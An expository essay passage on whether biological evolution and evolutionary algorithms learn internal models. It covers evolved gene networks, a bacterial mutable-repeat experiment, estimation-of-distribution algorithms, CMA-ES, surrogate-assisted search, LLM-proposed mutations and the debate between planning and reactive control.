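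Parter and colleagues then tested the circuits on goals they had never faced. They mixed the two kinds of population in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over. Circuits that had evolved under changing goals won about 75 per cent of the contests when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and about 70 per cent when one part was entirely new. In the same tests on simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into particular shapes, the molecules that had evolved under changing goals won about 68 per cent of the contests with new combinations, but showed no significant advantage when a part was new.

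### Learning three forms and producing eight

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked what conditions allow this kind of generalisation. They simulated an organism whose genome set the starting activity of its genes and the strength of each connection between them. The network of genes turned the starting activity into an adult form, which they drew as an insect with or without features such as antennae, front wings, back wings and a tail. Eight combinations of features made up the class of target forms, but the environment favoured only three of these during evolution, switching from one to the next at intervals. The simulation kept a mutation only if it raised fitness in the current environment, so future usefulness could not help a mutation spread.

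To test what the network had stored, Kouvaris and colleagues fixed its connections, gave it 5,000 random starting patterns and counted the adult forms that developed. When the environment had switched every two generations, the network produced a single compromise form that matched none of the three targets. When it had switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it had switched every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the class, which selection had never favoured. No switching rate produced all eight members of the class.

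The missing forms reflect overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning in which a learner trained for too long on a few examples starts to memorise their accidental details. In the simulation, the match to past targets kept improving, while the match to the rest of the class improved at first and then got worse. Machine-learning engineers often reduce overfitting by penalising complexity. When Kouvaris and colleagues reduced fitness for every connection, in a way that favoured fewer connections, the network produced all eight forms, including the five it had never been selected for. Adding random noise to the targets helped only slightly, and a very large penalty on connections prevented the network from storing anything useful.

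These results are encouraging for the view that evolution can learn, but the researchers chose a class of forms that suited the method. The features in the eight forms could vary independently, and a penalty on connections favours networks that treat features independently. In nature, the features in useful combinations might depend on one another in ways that such a penalty would erase from the network.

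Unlike gene frequencies alone, a network that produces all eight forms holds information about cases it hasn't been exposed to. It is closest to a fitness model, because the forms it produces most often are likely to score well in familiar kinds of environments. It generates promising candidates instead of scoring them, much like the engineers' algorithms that fit an explicit distribution to successful designs. But it isn't an environment model, because it doesn't represent what an organism does or what happens next.

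### A gene that mutates between two needed states

Simulations show that selection could shape mutation in this way if real genomes offer suitable material. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, looked for the effect in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some of its cells make extra cellulose and form a mat on the surface of still broth. Once a mat exists, mutants that don't make the extra cellulose can do well by living in it. When those mutants use up the oxygen in the broth, mat-formers have the advantage again.

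The researchers ran four populations of eight lineages each and required every lineage to mutate back and forth between these two types. Each round started from one colony of a single type, so the other type had to arise by new mutation. Mat-formers had six days to produce the other type, and the other type had three days to produce mat-formers. The researchers then spread a sample on a plate. If they found colonies of the required type, they used one to start the next round. If not, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

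One population died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the successful lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised the mutation rate throughout the genome 300-fold and 350-fold. This made the required mutations more likely, but also harmful ones.

The fourth population, which went through 80 switches, evolved a more precise solution. The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, but one regulatory gene came to account for 59 per cent of the switches. When copying this gene, the cell sometimes repeated a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, near its start. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene. The cell then makes cellulose and joins the mat. If a later copying error removes the extra seven letters, the gene works again and the cell switches back.

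Repeated sequences are prone to this kind of error, and more copies make it more frequent. One extra copy raised the rate of such errors in the gene to several hundred times the original, and five extra copies raised it more than 10,000-fold. The rate in the rest of the genome didn't rise. As lineages came to rely on the repeat, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch.

Selection can't reward future benefits, but Barnett and colleagues found that it could still favour a mutation rate by acting on both cells and lineages. Each step in the gene's history, including a series of mutations that made the cell read the gene more often, helped the cells when it arose by producing the type they needed then. But different lineages had reached the same type through different mutations, some of which made the next switch easier. Lineages with dead-end mutations went extinct, and those with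 the mutable gene replaced them.

In a harsher follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average and as many as sixteen. The mutation rate had adjusted to the faster pace of change.

This qualifies the claim that mutations arise without regard to what would help. An individual error in the repeat still happens whether or not the cell needs to switch, but the error rate there is high because earlier lineages needed to switch often. In the comparison with aircraft tracking, the mutation table has come to resemble the way the environment changes. The stored information consists only of two states and roughly how often the lineage must move between them. The gene doesn't detect that a switch is coming, whereas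 some microbes use one signal to prepare for another within their own lifetimes. In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey speaks only of "what appears to be 'foresight'".

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was contrived, because it strictly enforced competition between lineages. They think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they must keep changing to escape a host's immune system, and such bacteria do carry many genes with mutable repeats. Only one of the four populations evolved the mutable gene, so the experiment shows that such a gene can evolve but gives little idea of how often it does.

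Adi Livnat's 2013 theory of interaction-based evolution makes a stronger claim, that natural selection works together with nonrandom mutation. He argues that the processes that generate mutations can combine information from several genes, so that combinations that selection has tested together leave a lasting effect. If he is right, mutation uses information about past success directly, and selection doesn't need to build a mutable site by eliminating whole lineages. Whether mutation can become biased towards useful outcomes at all remains controversial, and Livnat's theory is a more radical version of that idea. The bacterial experiment also makes the theory harder to confirm, because ordinary copying errors and competition between lineages can make a useful mutation arise unusually often. Such a mutation could be evidence for Livnat's mechanism, but its frequency alone doesn't distinguish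 between the two explanations.

### When the future differs from the past

A record of what worked is useful only if the future resembles the past. In the circuit experiments of Parter and colleagues, a history of changing goals gave no advantage when new goals were set at random, without the familiar structure. Populations with and without that history each won about half the contests. The memory was also easy to lose. When the goal stopped changing and there was even slight selection for smaller circuits, the ability to adapt quickly declined within a few tens of generations. Spare parts kept for other goals make a circuit larger, so selection removes them once they are no longer useful.

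But the same objection applies to every learned model. An animal with an accurate map of the fork would also go wrong if somebody moved the paths. Learned models differ in how much has to stay the same for them to work. The animal can cope with a change in the value of food as long as the paths don't move, while the circuits could cope with new combinations of the same parts. On this measure, evolved development is better than a bare list of past winners and worse than an environment model.

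A more serious limitation is that a population can't find out what an action would lead to without trying it. Suppose a mutable gene decides whether an animal at the fork is born to go left or right, and 1 in 100 offspring differ from their parent. While the food is good, this keeps right-goers at about 3 per cent. After the food goes bad, they become the majority in five generations. If only 1 in a million offspring differed, it would take eighteen. The mutable gene makes the switch thirteen generations faster, but the population still changes only because left-goers have fewer offspring.

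The developmental networks have the same limitation. The simulated insects could produce five forms that selection had never favoured, but nothing in the network compared those forms with the present environment to pick the right one. Past selection had improved the order in which forms were tried, but it had not provided a way to reject any of them before trial.

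## Evolutionary algorithms that build models of the fitness landscape

Researchers often picture fitness as a landscape, where each possible candidate is a point on the map and its fitness is the height of the ground. Unlike the bacteria and the simulated insects, some engineered evolutionary algorithms build up information about the shape of this landscape. Some keep an explicit record of what good candidates have in common and generate new ones from it. Others predict how well a candidate will score and discard the unpromising ones before a resource-intensive test.

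### Two meanings of "model-based"

In optimisation research, a model-based search fits a probability distribution to good candidates and draws new ones from it. In a 2004 survey, Mark Zlochin and colleagues contrasted this with instance-based search, which makes new candidates by altering or recombining stored ones, as a genetic algorithm does. In reinforcement learning, "model-based" instead describes an agent that chooses its actions by predicting what they will lead to.

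An algorithm can fit a distribution to good robot controllers without predicting anything about the ground the robot walks on. Optimisation researchers would call this algorithm model-based, but reinforcement learning researchers would call it model-free. Even optimisation researchers use "model-based" in different ways. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, lists evolution strategies separately from "model-based methods", which in that literature fit a simple formula to the scores.

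### One generation at four forks

Algorithms that draw candidates from a fitted distribution are called estimation-of-distribution algorithms. Hauschild and Pelikan (2011), in *A Survey of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, illustrate the simplest kind with short strings of 0s and 1s, and a version of their example also applies to the animal on the path.

Suppose the animal passes four forks in a row, with a piece of food on the left at each and nothing on the right. We can write a fixed policy as four digits, with 1 for left and 0 for right, and its fitness is the number of 1s. The algorithm starts with six random policies and keeps the best half:

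| Policy | Fitness | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 3 | yes |
| 1101 | 3 | yes |
| 0111 | 3 | yes |
| 0110 | 2 | no |
| 0100 | 1 | no |
| 0010 | 1 | no |

The algorithm then calculates the share of 1s at each position among the three survivors, which is 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. These four numbers are the whole model. To make a new policy, the algorithm draws each digit separately, using these numbers as the probabilities of drawing a 1. The probability of drawing the best policy, 1111, is now 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1, or about 30 per cent, although none of the original six was 1111. A new batch of six has an 88 per cent chance of including it, and the expected fitness of a candidate has risen from 2.2 to 3.

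Recombining two of the survivors could also have produced 1111, but this algorithm can discard the survivors once it has the four numbers. One variant, the compact genetic algorithm, keeps no population and stores only the probabilities, which are in effect gene frequencies. It draws two candidates, tests them, and wherever they differ, moves the probability slightly towards the winner's digit.

The fourth probability in the example is 1, so the algorithm will never again try turning right at the fourth fork, just as selection without mutation can't bring back a lost type. Some versions prevent this by making small random changes to the probabilities in each generation.

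### When one choice depends on another

Four separate probabilities are enough only if the best choice at one fork doesn't depend on the choices at the others. Suppose a policy now scores 4 if it goes left at every fork, and otherwise scores 3 minus its number of left turns. Across all sixteen policies, those that go left at any given fork average 1.125, and those that go right there average 1.5. Selection therefore tends to lower all four probabilities of going left, and the search moves towards always going right (0000), which scores 3, and away from always going left (1111), which scores 4.

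Hauschild and Pelikan ran a larger version of this trap, with fifty digits in ten groups of five and a hundred candidates per generation. When their model stored a separate probability for each digit, the whole population consisted of 0s by generation 27. They then used a model that stored a probability for every combination of digits within a group, and the population reached the best solution in a little over 20 generations. This model is larger because a group of four digits, for example, has sixteen combinations and needs fifteen probabilities instead of four. Some algorithms also use the surviving candidates to determine which digits belong together.

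Unlike a list of past winners, a model of this kind records which parts of the problem interact, but it may later lose this information. *Bivariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms Can Find an Exponential Number of Optima* (2023) describes an earlier study in which an algorithm's more flexible model matched the structure of two hard test problems best in the middle of the run and became simpler towards the end. This makes sense for a model whose purpose is to generate good candidates. Once nearly every candidate is 1111, the algorithm only needs to set every bit to 1, and it no longer needs to record that three 1s are worse than none.

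### What a covariance matrix records

When candidates are lists of continuous numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, the best-known method of this type is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the rule by which it generates candidates:

x = m + σy, with y drawn from N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and N(0, C) is a bell curve in many dimensions. The covariance matrix C is a table that sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. For two weights, it contains the variance of each weight and the covariance between them, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together.

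After each generation, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates, and changes C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. In the simplest version, which uses only the best step y,

C ← (1 − c) C + c yyᵀ

where c is a learning rate and yyᵀ is the table of products of the step's components. Hansen gives an example with c = 0.17. The cloud starts out round, with both variances at 1 and a covariance of 0. The first successful step is (−0.59, −2.2), which is mostly along the second weight. Putting it into the formula changes the variances to 0.89 and 1.65 and the covariance to 0.22. The next successful step is (0.97, 1.5), after which they are 0.90, 1.75 and 0.43. The correlation between the two weights has gone from 0 to 0.18 to 0.34, so the algorithm increasingly tries changing both weights in the same direction.

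These two steps pointed in opposite directions, but both increased the covariance because yyᵀ is the same for a step and its reverse. C therefore stores the line along which successful steps lay, but not their direction along it. The full algorithm recovers some of this lost information by adding up successive movements of m, since steps in the same direction accumulate and opposite steps cancel. It also uses several good candidates from each generation. Older steps gradually have less influence on C. For a problem with twenty weights and the equivalent of four parents, Hansen's suggested learning rate means that about 63 per cent of the information in C comes from the last hundred generations.

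C is also related to the shape of the landscape. Near a smooth peak, a table of second derivatives called the Hessian describes how sharply the score falls in each direction. If the score falls a hundred times as sharply along one weight as along another, a good search should take steps ten times as wide along the gentler one. The cloud has this shape when C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, which Hansen regards as the ideal that the algorithm approaches.

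Hansen cites strong empirical evidence for this claim but notes that it lacks a rigorous proof. *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies* (2018) proves a related result. If we repeatedly draw a batch of candidates around any point on a quadratic landscape and keep only the best of each batch, the covariance of the selected candidates approaches the inverse Hessian, up to a constant factor, as the batches grow. The result doesn't apply directly to CMA-ES, which uses small batches and moves its sampling distribution as it searches. Gissler reports a later proof that CMA-ES itself converges when the landscape has elliptical contours.

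Gissler's own theorem concerns a simpler strategy that adapts only its step size. In a problem where lower scores are better, if the strategy starts close enough to the bottom of a valley and with small enough steps, it very probably converges to that point, even if there are much deeper valleys elsewhere. The theorem requires no assumptions about the landscape outside that neighbourhood, so a search can work well using only local information.

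C describes the shape of a peak but not its height, so it isn't quite a fitness model. With C and m, one can guess which of two candidates near the peak will do better, but not what either will score.

### Predicting scores to save trials

Engineers train a separate model, called a surrogate, on past trials to predict the scores of new candidates. Suppose a wind-tunnel test of a wing takes a day. The algorithm can breed a thousand wing designs, use the surrogate to estimate their performance in a few seconds, and send only the ten with the best predictions to the tunnel. It then adds the ten results to the surrogate's training data and repeats the process. Selection therefore acts mostly on predictions, which natural selection cannot do.

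*Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, describes a method called evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription. Engineers train one network, the predictor, to estimate the outcome of an action in a given context. They then evolve a second network, the prescriptor, which chooses an action for a given context. Candidate prescriptors are scored with the predictor instead of being tried in the real world, so bad ones do no harm. The chapter's examples include medicine, where nobody would test thousands of random treatment policies on patients.

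The chapter compares this method with PPO, a model-free method that uses a critic, on a simple problem. The context was a number x, the action was a number y, and the reward was highest when the point (x, y) lay on a sine wave and fell steadily with distance from it. In each episode, the researchers tried one random pair of context and action, retrained the predictor on all the pairs so far, and evolved prescriptors against it for twenty generations. By 75 episodes, the best prescriptor had converged on the sine wave. PPO took more than 3,000 episodes to learn a good approximation.

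This comparison includes only real trials. The surrogate method did far more computing per trial, so it is worth using when trials take a lot of time or resources and computing takes little. The task also suited the surrogate method, because a reward that changes smoothly with two numbers is easy to predict.

### How the predictor fails

A surrogate is reliable only near its data, and a search for high scores tends to move away from them. Suppose a robot has walked 2, 3 and 4 metres with strides of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. A straight line fits these results perfectly and predicts 10 metres for a stride of 100 centimetres, but the robot falls over at that stride. The search will choose the longest stride available, because the line is highest there. If the surrogate had instead predicted low scores for some good strides, the search would have avoided them, so selection favours candidates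 whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

This happens even without extrapolation, and it gets worse as we screen more candidates. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their predicted scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The candidate with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average if we choose from ten, and by about 3.2 if we choose from a thousand.

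Another problem is that data from human decisions include only the outcomes of what people chose to do. If doctors have given a drug only to young patients, their records can't show what it does to old ones, but a search may well find a policy that gives it to everybody. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* argues that its predictors can evaluate policies by capturing statistical correlations between contexts, actions and outcomes, without simulating the processes behind them. That seems right for policies close to what people have already tried, but doubtful for the unusual ones that make evolutionary search attractive.

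The standard remedy is to test the best candidates in the real environment and retrain the predictor on the results, which adds data in the region where the search has gone. The sine-wave experiment suggests that evaluating candidates with a succession of different predictors may also help. After 15 episodes, the predictor was still badly wrong, and the policy that would have maximised its predictions was highly irregular, but the evolved prescriptors were much closer than that policy to the true sine wave. The chapter's explanation is that good prescriptors survive for several generations while the predictor keeps changing, so they have to do well according to many predictors with different errors. This is plausible, but other features of the experiment may also have helped. Twenty generations leave little time to exploit a predictor's mistakes, and the random choice of pairs spread the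 data over the whole range.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, large language models propose the changes instead, and automatic tests score the resulting programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolve learning rules in the same way. A learning rule is the code that determines how an agent changes its policy after experience.

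To mutate a rule, the language model rewrites one coherent component of it. In crossover, it combines two rules, chosen partly for their fitness and partly for how much their code differs. It also receives a summary of how training went and a description of what the agent can observe and do. Sygkounas and colleagues prohibited several standard mechanisms, including critics and Q-learning's method of updating one estimate from another, to see whether unfamiliar rules would emerge.

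The language model made new rules more likely to be worth testing, but selection still relied on full trials. Each new rule had to train agents on five simulated tasks, five times per task, and it entered the population only if its fitness was at least the population's average. Each population produced 24 new rules per generation, which required 600 training runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four powerful graphics processors.

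We could measure this improvement by replacing the language model with random edits and allowing the same number of trials. Sygkounas and colleagues argue that random edits would rarely yield a working rule, since the parts of a training program depend closely on one another. Their comparison of two language models indirectly supports this. After ten generations, the best rules had a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. Selection and testing were the same, so the quality of the proposals evidently made a large difference. But there were only two runs with each language model, and the comparison doesn't measure how much better either was than random edits.

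The language model is harder to classify. It generates new programs instead of predicting their scores, so it is not strictly a fitness model. It resembles the fitted distribution of an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which makes good candidates more likely to be generated. Unlike that distribution, it was trained on human writing before the search began, so it can make sensible proposals in the first generation.

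The language model might also contain a model of the environment. It could choose a change by predicting how an agent trained with the new rule would behave. Or it could reproduce patterns from published code that tend to work, without predicting any behaviour. The evolved program would look the same in both cases. Several of the tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, are textbook exercises that language models have probably read about many times.

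A test like outcome devaluation could help separate these possibilities. Experimenters could swap the effects of two actions in a task for which the algorithm is evolving policies, describe the change to the language model in words, and look at its first proposals before running any trials. If the proposals suited the altered task, and the alteration was too unusual to appear in published examples, the language model would have predicted something about how the environment responds. Random mutation and a distribution fitted to previously selected policies would both fail this test, because neither can use the description.

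### What the engineer chooses to predict

Surrogates show that a process of variation, selection and inheritance can use a model. Whether the model helps after the environment changes depends on what it predicts. If the food at the fourth fork turned poisonous, a surrogate that predicts only scores would, like any fitness model, keep rating 1111 highest until new trials corrected it.

Some surrogates do better because they predict the outcomes of actions instead of the scores of candidates. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes a land-use project in which the predictor estimates how much carbon a change in the use of a piece of land will release or absorb. A separate calculation gives the share of land changed, which the policies should keep low. If governments decided that carbon mattered twice as much, the researchers could keep the predictor and look for new policies without collecting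 new data. In the chapter's example of the video game Flappy Bird, the predictor is a model of the environment. It estimates the game's next state from its current state and an action, and the policies evolve inside this learned simulator.

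## Do evolved organisms need internal models? Two opposed views

An engineer can use a surrogate model to reject a bad policy before anyone tries it. Natural selection can't, but an organism that predicts the results of its actions can at least reject a bad action before taking it. Some writers expect selection to favour such organisms. Others think evolved organisms mostly manage without predicting, by responding continuously to what they sense.

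### Why selection might favour agents that plan

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, made the case for prediction in a comment on *Non-myopia Stories*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post imagines training a hundred AI systems to collect stamps. In the inner loop, gradient descent adjusts each system's weights every ten days. In the outer loop, the trainers copy the weights of the fifty best collectors over those of the fifty worst every fifty days. The post concludes that the outer loop will select systems that maximise stamps over the whole training period, even though the inner loop rewards them only for each day's stamps.

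The commenter faul_sname doubted this and expected the outer loop to produce systems that repeat the kinds of behaviour that brought in stamps before. Such systems might prepare for the future out of habit, without comparing how many stamps each possible action would bring.

Branwen replied that these systems would lose to any that could plan. Suppose a stamp shop posts a notice that it is about to move. A collector that only repeats what has worked will keep going to the old address until its losses change its behaviour or selection removes it. A collector that can use the notice to predict that the building will be empty avoids those losses. The outer loop can favour the second collector without a model, because it only has to compare how many stamps each collector has.

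In a later exchange, *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm*, Branwen describes a series of nested learners. Evolution, a model-free process at the level of the species, produces animals that use model-free learning, and some of these go on to build models. His essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains that the outer process, which works through death and reproduction, is slow and wastes a lot of experience but measures real success, whereas a faster inner learner may be wrong about what is good for it.

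Branwen's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses the game's rules to work out where possible moves would lead. A neural network suggests which moves to examine and estimates the chance of winning from positions where the search stops before the game ends. Branwen argues that AlphaZero would still plan if an evolution strategy had set every weight in the network, because it would still search through future positions before moving.

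Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues tried something close to this in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020). They trained a population of Go players of this type and repeatedly replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. The resulting player won up to 74 per cent of its games against a comparable program, while a player trained without a population won 47 per cent.

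This shows that selection without a model can improve a planner, but not that it would produce one. The engineers had already written the search and supplied the rules of Go. In nature, selection can't favour planning until variation has produced at least a crude planner, and that planner has to do better than its rivals from the start.

### Bad estimates, opponents and simpler rules

faul_sname thought that planning would win only under demanding conditions. The agent's predictions would have to be very accurate, because an agent that always takes the action with the best predicted result will favour the actions it overrates, just as a search through a surrogate does. Branwen answered that an animal at a fork can only go left or right, so it has no extreme option to be wrong about, and that an overestimate may usefully lead it to explore. This is convincing for two options, but less so for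 long plans, which are so numerous that some will look good only because of errors in the model.

An opponent can also search for an agent's mistakes. faul_sname cited research on KataGo, a strong Go program of the same type as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo but lost easily to human amateurs. Branwen replied that players without search are usually even easier to exploit, and the first results support him. The adversary won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search, and over 50 per cent when it searched enough to be close to superhuman. But a later adversary won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, so search doesn't remove the weakness. KataGo had a perfect model of the rules throughout but misjudged who was winning, and a player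 that doesn't search relies even more on such judgements.

faul_sname's remaining objection matters most for evolution. Selection might find a simpler rule first, and the rule might do better than planning for the same amount of computation. Branwen called this irrelevant wherever planning is useful, and added that model-free learning can need enormous amounts of experience. But whether planning is useful is the point at issue. If an animal can smell bad food from the fork, an inborn rule to turn away from the smell will protect it as well as any plan. The rule fails when the news arrives in a form that the animal's ancestors never encountered.

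Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, disputed a different part of Branwen's account, the claim that AlphaZero aims to win. AlphaZero searches for positions that its network rates highly, and Turner argued that these ratings may track something that only correlated with winning during training. Branwen answered that a long enough search reaches the real end of the game, where errors in the ratings no longer matter. For most of a game of Go, actual searches stop far short of the end, so Turner's description seems closer to how the program plays. On either account, AlphaZero chooses moves by predicting where they lead.

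### Robots without a central map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that simple rules could go much further than most researchers supposed. Many robots then built an internal map from their sensors, planned a path on it and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if anything had moved in the meantime. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots built in layers, each of which connected sensing to action. In one robot, the lowest layer made it move away from nearby obstacles, the second made it wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the third made it head for distant places. The robot didn't need to remember where a chair was, because it could detect the chair whenever it came near. Brooks concluded that it is often better to use the world as its own model.

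Brooks also appealed to the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, farming a little over 10,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving were the hard part, and that reasoning was fairly simple once they were in place. This inference seems weak, because the late arrival of reasoning could also mean that it is hard to evolve, or that it would have been little use to most earlier organisms.

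Brooks argued against the central store of knowledge, with an entry for every object, that AI researchers expected an intelligent machine to have. He did not reject representation altogether, although his title suggests it and critics often read him that way, as Jordanous (2020) recounts in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. His student Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that followed walls, recorded the landmarks it passed and used the links between them to return to any landmark its user chose. Toto had a map, but the map was spread over the same kind of simple units that produced its other behaviour.

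### A vehicle with two wires

In *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that very simple machines can appear to act with purpose. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns.

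Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left. The left sensor receives more light, so it might drive the right wheel at 6 centimetres a second while the right sensor drives the left wheel at 4. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at about 11 degrees a second. As it turns, the two readings become equal and it straightens out. If it turns too far, the right sensor receives more light and the vehicle turns back. The light gets brighter as the vehicle approaches, so it speeds up until it hits the lamp.

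Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive. If we uncross the wires, the vehicle turns away from the lamp, and he called this version a coward. Either design could easily evolve, since they differ only in where two wires end. Neither vehicle could respond to a change in the lamp's value, so the aggressive one would still drive into the lamp if it became harmful.

### A steam governor and an evolved agent

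The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar point with a real machine in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). Factories needed steam engines to run at a constant speed, but an engine's speed changes with its load and steam pressure. In James Watt's governor, the engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When it slows down, the arms fall and open the valve. A different device could control the speed by repeatedly measuring it, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating how far to move the valve and moving it. Watt's governor works without the measurement, comparison or calculation.

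Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, Ω the spindle's speed, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. If the speed stays constant, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(lΩ²). For arms half a metre long, that angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

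Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the two have a simple correspondence only once the arms have settled. The rest of the time, each continuously changes the other. The philosopher William Bechtel later replied that the angle does stand for the speed, since the governor uses it to adjust the valve. On either view, the governor doesn't meet the tests for having an environment model. An observer could decode the speed from settled arms, but nothing in the governor predicts what the engine will do next.

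The governor did not evolve, but Randall Beer applied the same kind of analysis to a simulated agent that did, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The agent could move left and right while a circle or diamond fell towards it. An evolutionary algorithm selected agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven distance sensors fed a network of fourteen neurons, two of which controlled the agent's movement.

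The best agent centred itself under the object and moved back and forth, and this scanning either settled under a circle or turned into a retreat from a diamond. The agent didn't identify the shape first and then act. Beer swapped one shape for the other during the fall to test when the agent became committed to a response. It responded to the new shape if the swap came early and to the old shape if it came late, but there was no single moment when it decided.

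Beer then described the network, body and falling object with one set of equations. As the agent moved, its sensor readings changed, which kept shifting the state the network was heading towards. He could explain the agent's choice by this interaction, without identifying an internal state that stood for "circle". But the task made few demands on memory or prediction, since the agent could usually sense the object and a diamond looks wider than a circle from below. Later researchers measured how much such evolved networks represent.

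### Absent and abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this objection in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), a reply to Brooks, van Gelder (whose argument was already circulating) and others. They accepted that a system can handle many tasks by staying in contact with its surroundings, but thought these tasks were a poor guide to thought in general. They call other tasks "representation-hungry".

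Some of these tasks depend on things that are absent, such as next winter's food supply, or that may never exist, such as the result of an action the agent decides against. Others depend on abstract features, such as value. A painting, a ring and a letter may all be valuable but share no colour, shape or smell, so a burglar who takes only valuable things must respond to something that no simple sensor detects.

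The animal at the fork faces the first of these problems if it learns elsewhere that the food has gone bad. It can't sense the food from the fork, so it must remember that the food is bad and also know that the left path leads to it. It would therefore need at least a small environment model to change its choice on the next trip.

Some researchers have tried to explain even these cases without representations. In *A Non-representational Approach to Imagined Action* (2002), Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager asked people to judge, without trying, whether they could move a distant object with rods of different lengths. The answers depended partly on which rods people had seen before, and an equation with two stable states, for yes and no, reproduced this pattern. But the equation takes the rod's length as given and describes how a person settles on an answer. It doesn't explain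 how the person relates the rod to a reach they haven't made, so Clark and Toribio's objection still applies.

### The dispute over bodily movement

Many neuroscientists believe the brain uses internal models even for simple movements such as reaching for a cup. In the standard theory, an inverse model computes the motor commands for the desired movement, and a forward model uses a copy of those commands to predict the sensory feedback. If the actual feedback differs from the prediction, the brain corrects the movement and adjusts both models.

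In *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, Mangalam (2025) rejects this theory and argues that movement comes from continuous interaction between body, nervous system and surroundings. In a common example from this tradition, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that its image keeps rising steadily, without calculating where it will land. This method stops working if the fielder looks away.

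Mangalam's best argument is that researchers infer internal models from behaviour, and a model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. He says studies of reaching, for example, often treat variation as a sign of forward models without separately checking that the brain contains them. Researchers also use "internal model" for a loose metaphor, a mathematical tool and a literal mechanism in the brain. If the evidence for the mechanism is poor, they can say they meant only the metaphor.

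This is a fair warning, but some claims about internal models can be tested. Outcome devaluation can produce evidence against a model, because an animal that plans should change its choice before it experiences the new outcome. Mangalam gives "a resounding no" to the question of whether these models accurately describe how living things control movement, but elsewhere he calls the evidence on whether the brain compares predictions with sensations inconclusive. The second position seems easier to defend.

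He also argues that an internal model would need something inside the brain to interpret it, which would need its own interpreter, and so on. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since it compares numbers and makes a move without any inner interpreter. Another argument is that variation in human movement, which standard models treat as random noise, has structure over many timescales. This counts against the noise assumption, but a brain could still make predictions while controlling a body that varies this way.

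Mangalam adds that living things arose through piecemeal adaptation, so we shouldn't expect them to resemble machines with a separate controller. Evolution has no designer, so the analogy with engineering is indeed unreliable. But piecemeal adaptation also produced eyes with lenses much like those in cameras, so it doesn't rule out a predictor in the brain.

### Definitions, tasks and costs

Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a model. Branwen and faul_sname both use "model-based" for an agent that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Branwen could therefore accept that the governor, Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent have no model, and still expect selection to favour planners elsewhere. Van Gelder and Mangalam go further and doubt that states inside such systems stand for anything outside them. A system can also represent its surroundings without planning.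 faul_sname's example was OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity, although it never searches ahead.

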